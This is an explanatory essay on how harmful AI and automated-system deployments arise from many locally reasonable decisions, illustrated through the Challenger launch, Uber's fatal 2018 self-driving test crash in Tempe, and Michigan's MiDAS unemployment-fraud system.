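# How harmful AI deployments arise with no single decision-maker choosing the harm

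## What accident research says about harm that nobody chose

AI systems have injured people, wrongly taken money from them and given them harmful advice in cases where nobody involved intended harm. Typically, one organisation built the system, another bought it, and several people in each approved some part of how it would work. Each could give a sensible reason for the part they played, and the harm came from the way those parts combined.

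Researchers studied accidents of this kind for decades before AI came into wide use, mainly in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight. Their central claim is that an organisation can cause a disaster through *locally reasonable choices*, meaning decisions that are defensible given the information, duties and incentives each person had at the time.

An organisation in trouble can also use the claim that nobody chose the harm as a convenient excuse. To judge whether the claim is honest, it helps to ask who made each choice, what that person knew at the time, and whether anyone had enough information to recognise the danger the choices created together. If someone had that information and carried on, the case is ordinary wrongdoing. If someone had it but could not stop the work, the fault lies in how the organisation divided authority. If nobody had it, firing the people involved may change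 very little, because their successors will do the same jobs with the same partial view.

### The problem of many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson named the moral side of this difficulty the *problem of many hands*, meaning the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a harm to which many people contributed. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it becomes hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and he proposed to keep asking whether individual people are responsible.

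Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was among its causes and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Applying these conditions mostly means judging which excuses are valid. One common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in a large organisation, but if it excused one person it would also excuse every possible replacement, and no one would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose their options, which leaves open whether they chose well among them.

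Ignorance is the most relevant excuse in these cases, but it excuses people only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish a job fast. Failing to see the combined effect of many people's decisions is therefore not automatically a defence, and some people have a duty to look for that effect as part of their job.

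The damage from an oil spill or a banking collapse can be greater than the people involved can fairly be blamed for, even when all their identifiable errors are added together. Besides examining past errors, Thompson would give named people a continuing duty to monitor how the organisation is built and to change it or press for changes. If they neglect that duty, a later inquiry can question them about it. He wants these overseers to be both independent and well informed, but admits that these aims conflict, because the best information comes from long friendships inside the organisation. He also argues that an inquiry has to find individual errors before it can separate them from structural defects. He therefore sees a serious drawback in the decision by the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 not to assign personal blame.

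### How accidents build up

While Thompson asks who should answer for a harm, accident theorists ask how it came about, and they describe importantly different mechanisms. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts the work of the British sociologist Barry Turner, who in the 1970s found "failures of foresight" behind large disasters. People had overlooked early warning signs because of what they already believed about hazards and how to avoid them. Such signs can accumulate over a long time, which Turner called the incubation period, without anyone suppressing them. If a sign doesn't fit the accepted picture of the danger, people may interpret it as something else, or it may reach someone who has no reason to think it important.

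The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. His *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, singled out two properties of dangerous systems. In a system with *complex interaction*, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot follow as they happen. A *tightly coupled* system has little slack, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition.

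Perrow held that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have this kind of accident, however well people run it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that reorganising does not easily solve the problem, because decentralising decisions loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising them reduces complexity but tightens the coupling. Other researchers responded by studying organisations that run dangerous technology for long periods without major accidents, such as aircraft carriers. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises the habits of these organisations.

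In a more familiar model, from the British psychologist James Reason, an organisation protects itself with several layers of defence, such as a design rule, a test, an inspection and an alert operator. Each layer has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes open on the day, when an operator makes a mistake. Others are *latent conditions*, weaknesses that earlier decisions built into the system and that stay harmless until they combine with other events. A manager who cuts an inspection budget may have left years before the cut matters. In Williams and Yampolskiy's version, the holes move and change shape over time, so they must line up eventually. But that could take far longer than anyone will run the system, so knowing only that accidents are inevitable helps little in practice.

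The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation for why the holes grow. He thought of an organisation as working inside a space with three edges. Beyond the first it goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff cannot cope with the work, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. Managers and staff feel the first two edges every day and move away from them by saving money and effort. This tends to carry the organisation toward the third edge, which gives no daily signal. A good safety record makes the problem worse, because long spells without an accident breed complacency, as Williams and Yampolskiy describe. They also describe how local practice gradually departs from written procedure. The gap may do no harm for years, until an emergency requires people to follow the procedure exactly and they no longer can.

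Nancy Leveson, an American engineer, starts from accidents in which nothing broke. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) sets out her view that safety is a property of the whole system, since components that each meet their specifications can still do harm in combination. Safety then becomes a problem of control. Someone has to define the states the system must never enter, get accurate reports of its current state, and have the means to steer it away from the forbidden ones. An accident means that some part of this control loop failed, perhaps because the report went to a person who could not act on it.

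In one of their examples, an AI model for allocating care to high-risk patients in the United States used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how much care they needed. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. A check of how accurately the model predicted cost would have found nothing wrong.

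The theories give different answers to the third question of the test. Perrow implies that in the worst systems nobody could have foreseen the combined effect, while Turner implies that somebody could have. A follower of Leveson would ask whose job it was to foresee it and what reports that person received. Kroll and colleagues agree with Turner on the facts. They argue that in the best-known disasters, people knew the hazards in advance and the organisation did not act on them. The most closely studied case partly supports their argument.

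### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the American space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. A fault in one of its two solid rocket boosters caused the breakup. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings.

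The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back to 1977, when a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly at ignition instead of closing. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would matter much, but Marshall's engineers disagreed and wrote memos in 1978 and 1979 that called for a proper seal and rejected Thiokol's defence of the design. The Commission found no reply to the second memo, and Thiokol apparently received neither memo. In November 1981, the second shuttle flight came back with a primary ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches, the worst damage to a primary ring in that type of joint on any booster NASA recovered. Nobody reported the erosion at the top-level review before the next flight.

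The limits on acceptable risk then began to loosen. Marshall concluded in 1982 that the second ring could not be relied on as a backup, and in March 1983 NASA waived its requirement for a backup. Several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but extreme cases. When a flight in February 1984 damaged two rings, the engineers calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most. A laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal after losing 0.095 inches. Relying on that 0.005-inch margin, they recorded that later flights might also show erosion, which the design had ruled out, and that this was no reason to stop flying.

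A safety check probably made the damage more common. After assembling a booster, technicians blew air into each joint to test the seal, and in early 1984 NASA raised the standard pressure to make the test more reliable. The air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rubber rings, and at ignition those holes focused hot gas onto the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had shown a problem in the joints between segments, but more than half of the flights after the change did. Two engineers, one at Marshall and one at Thiokol, suspected the connection by April 1984.

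The American sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the records of these decisions at the National Archives in Washington. Her paper *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes an archive of more than 200,000 original documents from NASA and its contractors, including over 9,000 pages of legal testimony. She found that engineers and managers had treated each new case of damage as a raised risk, analysed it, and then redefined it as acceptable. In the first years, most flights came back without damage. When damage did appear, the engineers found a local cause and fixed it, and a flight without damage sometimes followed, even after damage had become common.

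Vaughan uses the term *normalization of deviance* for how people come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed yet. The warnings looked much weaker at the time than they do now. Her later essay *System Effects* sorts them into mixed signals, where a clean flight followed a damaged one; weak signals, where the circumstances seemed too odd to recur; and signals so frequent that they had become routine.

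Two wider conditions kept the belief in place. One was *production pressure*, the pressure from schedules, costs or competitors that makes safety work look like delay. NASA had won money for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent flights that would largely pay for themselves, so it was hard to justify halting them for long tests of a joint that seemed to work well enough. The other was *structural secrecy*, the way division of labour and reporting lines keep a warning from those who could act on it, without anyone hiding it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers could challenge only what the booster team showed them. The team also had numbers to defend its position. In July 1985 Marshall placed a formal constraint on launches because of the rings, and its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived it for six flights in a row. Neither the head of the shuttle programme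 nor the launch director knew the constraint existed.

On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past its O-rings. Thiokol's engineers held a telephone conference with NASA and recommended against launching below 53°F. Someone objected that a flight at 75°F had also shown soot. The engineers could not quantify their concern. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission, George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Thiokol's senior manager there told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed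 the recommendation.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." When evidence is inconclusive, the side that has to prove its case loses. The charts couldn't justify either a launch or a delay, so reversing the burden of proof decided the outcome without any new fact about the rings.

Thiokol had muted the telephone line during its private discussion, so the people at the other two sites did not know that its engineers still objected. Vaughan adds that those engineers did not know that people at the other sites expected the launch to be stopped. A NASA manager asked for further comments and heard none. Soon afterwards Mulloy spoke to the head of the shuttle programme about the weather facing the recovery ships but did not mention the argument over the rings. He thought it was a matter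 for his own level and had been resolved, and no launch rule required him to report it. The launch director testified that he would not have launched at that temperature had he known.

The participants compared only the flights that had suffered damage, and no one drew a chart of all the flights, which might have won the argument. In the Commission's table of all 24 earlier flights, all four launches with joints below 65°F had erosion or soot, while nine of the nineteen warmer flights with recovered boosters had no anomaly. Vaughan calls the link with cold conclusive. That is a little strong for these figures alone, because all four cold flights came after the change in the pressure test. Three of the eleven warmer flights after that change had no anomalies, so the pattern still holds, though more weakly, and the engineers could have presented it.

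### The amoral calculator

The first public explanation of the disaster was simpler. It held that NASA's managers needed the launches, knew the danger and launched anyway. Scholars call this the *amoral calculator* account, in which managers knowingly trade safety for gain and break rules whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected penalty. Some real cases fit it. Executives in an American price-fixing conspiracy admitted that they had known it was illegal. In a memo, Ford compared the cost of fixing a dangerous design in its Pinto model with the deaths the design would cause, valued at $200,000 each.

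In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan says that the Commission's report had made NASA's managers look amoral and calculating, but that the archives changed her mind. Actions that the Commission had taken for violations turned out to follow NASA's own rules. She concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct, and that following the rules had reassured people. She also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. That is a small sample, and she accepts that amoral calculation does happen.

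The Presidential Commission judged the same people more severely. It found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer." The head of the shuttle programme also testified that reviews of the seals in the summer of 1985 had bypassed his office, which he thought went against the documented reporting channels. Vaughan's finding that no rule was broken concerns the launch decisions, so it does not fully resolve that complaint. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission's view was essentially that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

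The two accounts can be reconciled by judging managers on what they should have known. Vaughan shows persuasively that nobody weighed seven lives against a schedule. But Thompson's standard for ignorance is whether a competent person in that job would have found out, and by that standard several managers bear considerable responsibility. The choice between the accounts matters most for remedies. The threat of punishment can deter people who are calculating, but it has little effect on those who believe they are following the rules. Vaughan argues that if only the people are replaced, their successors will face the same pressures. NASA moved or retired the managers responsible and reformed many procedures, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle *Columbia* after years of accepting another kind of damage.

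### Five safety layers, an invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared pressure can matter. Suppose an organisation has five safety layers, and each fails to catch a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all five miss the fault is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that a deadline presses on all five layers at once in 10% of cases, and that each then fails half the time. To keep every layer's average at 10%, its failure rate in the other 90% of cases must be about 5.6%. The chance that all five fail is then

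0.1 × 0.5⁵ + 0.9 × 0.056⁵ ≈ 0.0031,

or about once in 320 cases. That is more than 300 times as often, and almost all of it comes from the cases under pressure. Yet an auditor who examined any single layer would find the same 10% failure rate as before. Kroll and colleagues warn of the corresponding habit in real risk assessment, where analysts multiply small probabilities for separate components and dismiss the tiny result.

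In this example, adding a sixth layer under the same pressure would reduce joint failures only to about one in 640. Keeping five layers but shielding one from the pressure, so that it always fails 10% of the time, would reduce them to about one in 1,600. Shielding is hard in practice. Vaughan notes that NASA's internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking. NASA's outside safety panel was independent, but it inspected only at long intervals and seldom heard of a problem that the engineers had not already called serious.

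## Uber's automated test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This was probably the first death involving such a car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The employee behind the wheel, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

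The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's recorded data, video from inside the car and interviews with Uber's staff. AI researchers often cite the board, an independent federal agency, as a model for investigating AI incidents.

### The last six seconds

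Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to predict where the object would go. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated "other" objects as standing still.

The software also used an object's earlier positions, but only while the label stayed the same. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that when the label changed, as Herzberg's did repeatedly, the software ignored the object's history and started its prediction over.

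| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
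| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator turns the wheel |

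When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead. The software kept discarding her previous positions, which would have shown her moving steadily across the road. Until a second and a half before impact, it predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel alongside the car, and neither path led to a collision. The car was still travelling at about 44 mph when that prediction changed. It then slowed to about 41 mph, only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

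The software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept the pedestrian label long enough to work out the person's direction from their movement.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The car would then brake if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, but it would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe.

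The car travelled about 60 feet during the one-second delay, but removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. At the permitted rate of increase, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The software's best chance to avoid the collision had been in the four seconds before the delay.

### The decisions behind the crash

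Uber told investigators that it introduced the one-second delay because its unfinished software might detect dangers that did not exist and make the car swerve or brake violently. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, while the test car hit something in only two. The records do not show that needless braking caused the rear-end crashes, but those crashes could easily have made needless braking look like a greater danger than the test car hitting something.

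The delay was therefore locally reasonable as long as somebody else would brake in a real emergency. Uber relied on the operator to do this, but the car did not alert her until the one-second delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB accepted that a short delay could make technical sense in a system under development, but objected to combining it with a rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable.

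Production pressure may also have contributed, but the evidence is thin. Streetsblog (2018) relayed press reports that Uber had made the system less sensitive to unidentified objects and that it wanted to carry paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year. The first claim came from two anonymous sources, and the NTSB did not list a deadline among the causes.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving software was in control, and Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to do so. Both companies gave technical reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems.

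Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's braking system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove a real Volvo towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

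Uber's software could not replace the protection lost when Volvo's system was switched off, because of its limits on emergency braking. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had resolved the technical conflict between the two systems by changing its radar frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority.

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two employees. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside them and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and it assigned both jobs to the driver. This let the company put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, including General Motors' self-driving affiliate Cruise, used two people per car.

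The tablet replaced the second employee's official task but not the other benefits of having them in the car. A second person might have noticed Herzberg, and their presence would have made it harder for the operator to watch television. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

The change depended on one person staying alert while the car drove itself for hours. Research summarised by the NTSB gives good reason to doubt that people can do this, because they are poor at monitoring automation and tend to miss more of its failures when failures are rare. Researchers call this *automation complacency*. The operator had already completed the Tempe test route 73 times in self-driving mode. Streetsblog reported that Uber later acknowledged it had underestimated how difficult the operators' job would be.

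Uber could check on its operators because a camera in each car filmed them. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even with these limited checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, although its disciplinary rules called for dismissal. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

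At least some managers therefore knew that operators used their phones while supervising the cars. Other staff knew that the software held back emergency braking and that Volvo's system was off. Anyone who put these facts together could have recognised the danger, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The NTSB's reports do not identify who approved each choice or what that person knew about the other choices.

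Putting such facts together is normally a safety manager's job. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the self-driving division had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations also did the work of a safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe.

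The investigators recorded no reason for this arrangement. The division had grown from 40 employees to more than 1,000 since 2015, so its management may not have kept up. Uber instead pointed to company-wide values, one of which was "We do the right thing. Period." Those values made no one responsible for comparing the software's weaknesses with the operators' working conditions.

Uber's trainers taught operators to expect jaywalkers, and practised with motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers during tests. Yet the software's designers had not included jaywalking among the things a pedestrian might intend to do. This looks like structural secrecy, since one part of the company was preparing for a hazard that another had left out of its design.

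Arizona did not require Uber to submit a safety plan. The governor's 2015 executive order told state agencies to support self-driving tests. It required proof of financial responsibility and a licensed operator who could direct the car if necessary, but companies did not have to apply for permission. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement about safety only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber had an operator in every car, so it did not have to file one.

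Federal rules left the same gap. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration invited companies to submit safety assessments but did not require them or evaluate the ones it received. Traditionally, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. That division works badly when software drives and a person supervises it, because each regulator can see the problem as partly the other's. California did require companies to get a permit before testing.

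In Reason's model, several layers of defence should have stood between the software's mistake and Herzberg. But the braking delay, the removal of the second employee and Arizona's rules all relied on one operator paying attention, so the defences failed together when she looked down. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking, which left little else to protect Herzberg.

### What investigators and prosecutors concluded

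The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was that the operator, distracted by her phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road and the automated system. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to the company's inadequate safety culture.

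The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Tests found a high level of methamphetamine in her blood. Signs prohibited crossing there, although a brick pattern on the median looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and its finding of probable cause should not be read as a ranking of blame. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg thought even the word "accident" was misleading. In a statement attached to the report, he argued that the crash was predictable except for its exact time and place.

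In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury charged the car's operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

### The moral crumple zone

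Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) offers a way to understand this outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails. This protects the reputation of the technology and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

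Elish develops the idea from two earlier accidents. At Three Mile Island, the instruments misled the operators. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who misunderstood what was happening. The design of the controls also hid each pilot's actions from the other. News coverage of both accidents concentrated on the errors of the people at the controls.

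She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have examined the wider system. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose. By then inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

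The early reaction in Tempe followed the pattern she describes. Within days, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but would not rule out charges against the operator. Two months later, investigators published their first account of the software's failures and the disabled Volvo brakes.

The operator's conduct fits the concept less well. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact, and looked back up only about one second before it. She told investigators that she had put her personal phone away and been using the tablet, but records from the tablet and the streaming service contradicted her.

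She also had more control than the operators in Elish's earlier examples, because the car would have responded immediately if she had braked or steered. In a test four days later, under the same lighting, a police officer at the wheel could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

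By Thompson's standard, the operator bears real responsibility. Her failure to watch the road was a cause of Herzberg's death, she knew the rules prohibited using a phone, and nobody forced her to use one. Automation complacency helps explain why an operator's attention drifts, but it is a weaker excuse for starting a television show before the car left the garage. Her own conduct, not just Uber's design, exposed her to blame.

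Elish's idea is more persuasive as a criticism of blaming only the operator. Uber had given a lone operator a task that people are known to do badly, and it rarely checked the recordings even after catching 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Its managers did not need to foresee this crash to know that an operator would sometimes look away. Under Thompson's account of negligent ignorance, those responsible for the test programme should answer for that too.

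Uber's later changes addressed more of the risk than replacing the operator would have, because the next operator would have been in the same position. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car, installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. Its new software could predict jaywalking and kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

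In Uber's own simulation, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. This is weak evidence about safety in general, because the engineers already knew which crash they had to prevent. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so its original worry about sudden braking may still have been justified at 45 mph.

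## How public agencies buy AI, and Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Uber developed and operated the self-driving software in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg. Public agencies more often buy their software, so the people who write it and the people who answer for its decisions work for different organisations. *Procurement*, the process of choosing, contracting for and accepting a product, connects the two groups.

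In October 2013 Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which it had bought to detect unemployment insurance fraud. The state agency that ran MiDAS says its errors led to false accusations against about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, and a federal judge described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." Studies of AI in government still cite it often because it took over decisions that officials used to make.

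### What the state ordered

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was under heavy pressure after the 2008 recession. Unemployment in the state had risen above 14%, and Michigan had borrowed almost $4 billion from the federal government to pay claims (Michigan Public, 2011). The state's Auditor General estimated in 2011 that mistakes and fraud at the agency had cost taxpayers $260 million.

By then the agency was already replacing its old computer system. The most detailed public account of the purchase comes from a lawsuit that people accused of fraud brought against the vendors and agency staff. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that the state hired CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting company, to help write the request for proposals, which describes what a government wants and invites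 bids. CSG then ran the office that supervised the project. In August 2011 FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract to adapt one of its off-the-shelf products. The system cost $47 million according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), or $52 million according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

A second opinion in the same lawsuit, which the District Court issued in March 2021, quotes the request for proposals. The state wanted software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and would decide a case on existing information if someone had not answered a questionnaire. The state had therefore requested the most harmful feature of MiDAS before any company bid for the work.

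### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

MiDAS compared benefit claimants' records with the wages their employers had reported. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants who had opted for electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and the rest had 14. If no reply arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Some answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. The software had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from error.

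The questionnaire could also arrive long after the benefits had ended. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff named in the lawsuit, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. In May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud, on the ground that she had not replied. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380.

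Some of the mismatches came from how the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. If an employer did not supply weekly figures, the agency spread the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven. The agency's method gives her wages of $600 in every week, so she appears to have hidden income while claiming benefits, although she reported everything correctly. Australia's Robodebt scheme later relied on a similar calculation.

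MiDAS also lacked some of the data it needed, so it often issued fraud accusations based on incomplete information. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major fault in how the software imported data, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

After a finding of fraud, MiDAS automatically sent the claimant two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. It also sent a demand for the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. If a claimant neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS sent the federal and state tax authorities a request for the person's tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

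Staff could carry out every step except generating the questionnaire, and an examiner opened Cahoo's case. But staff who decided a case applied the same rules as the software, and it seems that nobody reviewed some cases. An agency witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but the agency's records showed the cases moving from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., with each change marked as automatic. The agency sent the notices to an address she had left and collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. Mendyk accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake.

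### What the state's own review found

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the fraud cases from the previous two years, which involved 49,910 people. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 cases in which the person had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and reviewers reversed 85% of those decisions. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and then passed them to investigators, and reviewers reversed 44% of those. Overall, they reversed about 44,000 cases, or 70%. The state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

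The more often quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of computer-made decisions, which Associated Press (2017) says became public in December 2016. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that the review covered just over 22,000 decisions. The 85% figure is better to use because it covers nearly twice as many.

The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. They could still owe the benefits, but not the penalty. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had given a different explanation in an interim count, published in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which attributed 72% of reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.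 That count covered only 14,454 cases, so the mix of causes may have changed as the review went on.

The 44% reversal rate is a good reason not to treat human review as a sufficient safeguard. An investigator who applies the same rules to the same faulty records will repeat many of the software's mistakes. But comparing the 44% and 85% rates does not reliably show how much human review helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

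### Who chose what, and what they took for granted

Michigan's legislators had set heavy penalties for fraud, and state law also required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and determine the facts. The penalties are easier to defend if an official has examined the evidence first, and legislators presumably assumed that one would. Under MiDAS, the agency still imposed the penalties, but without that examination.

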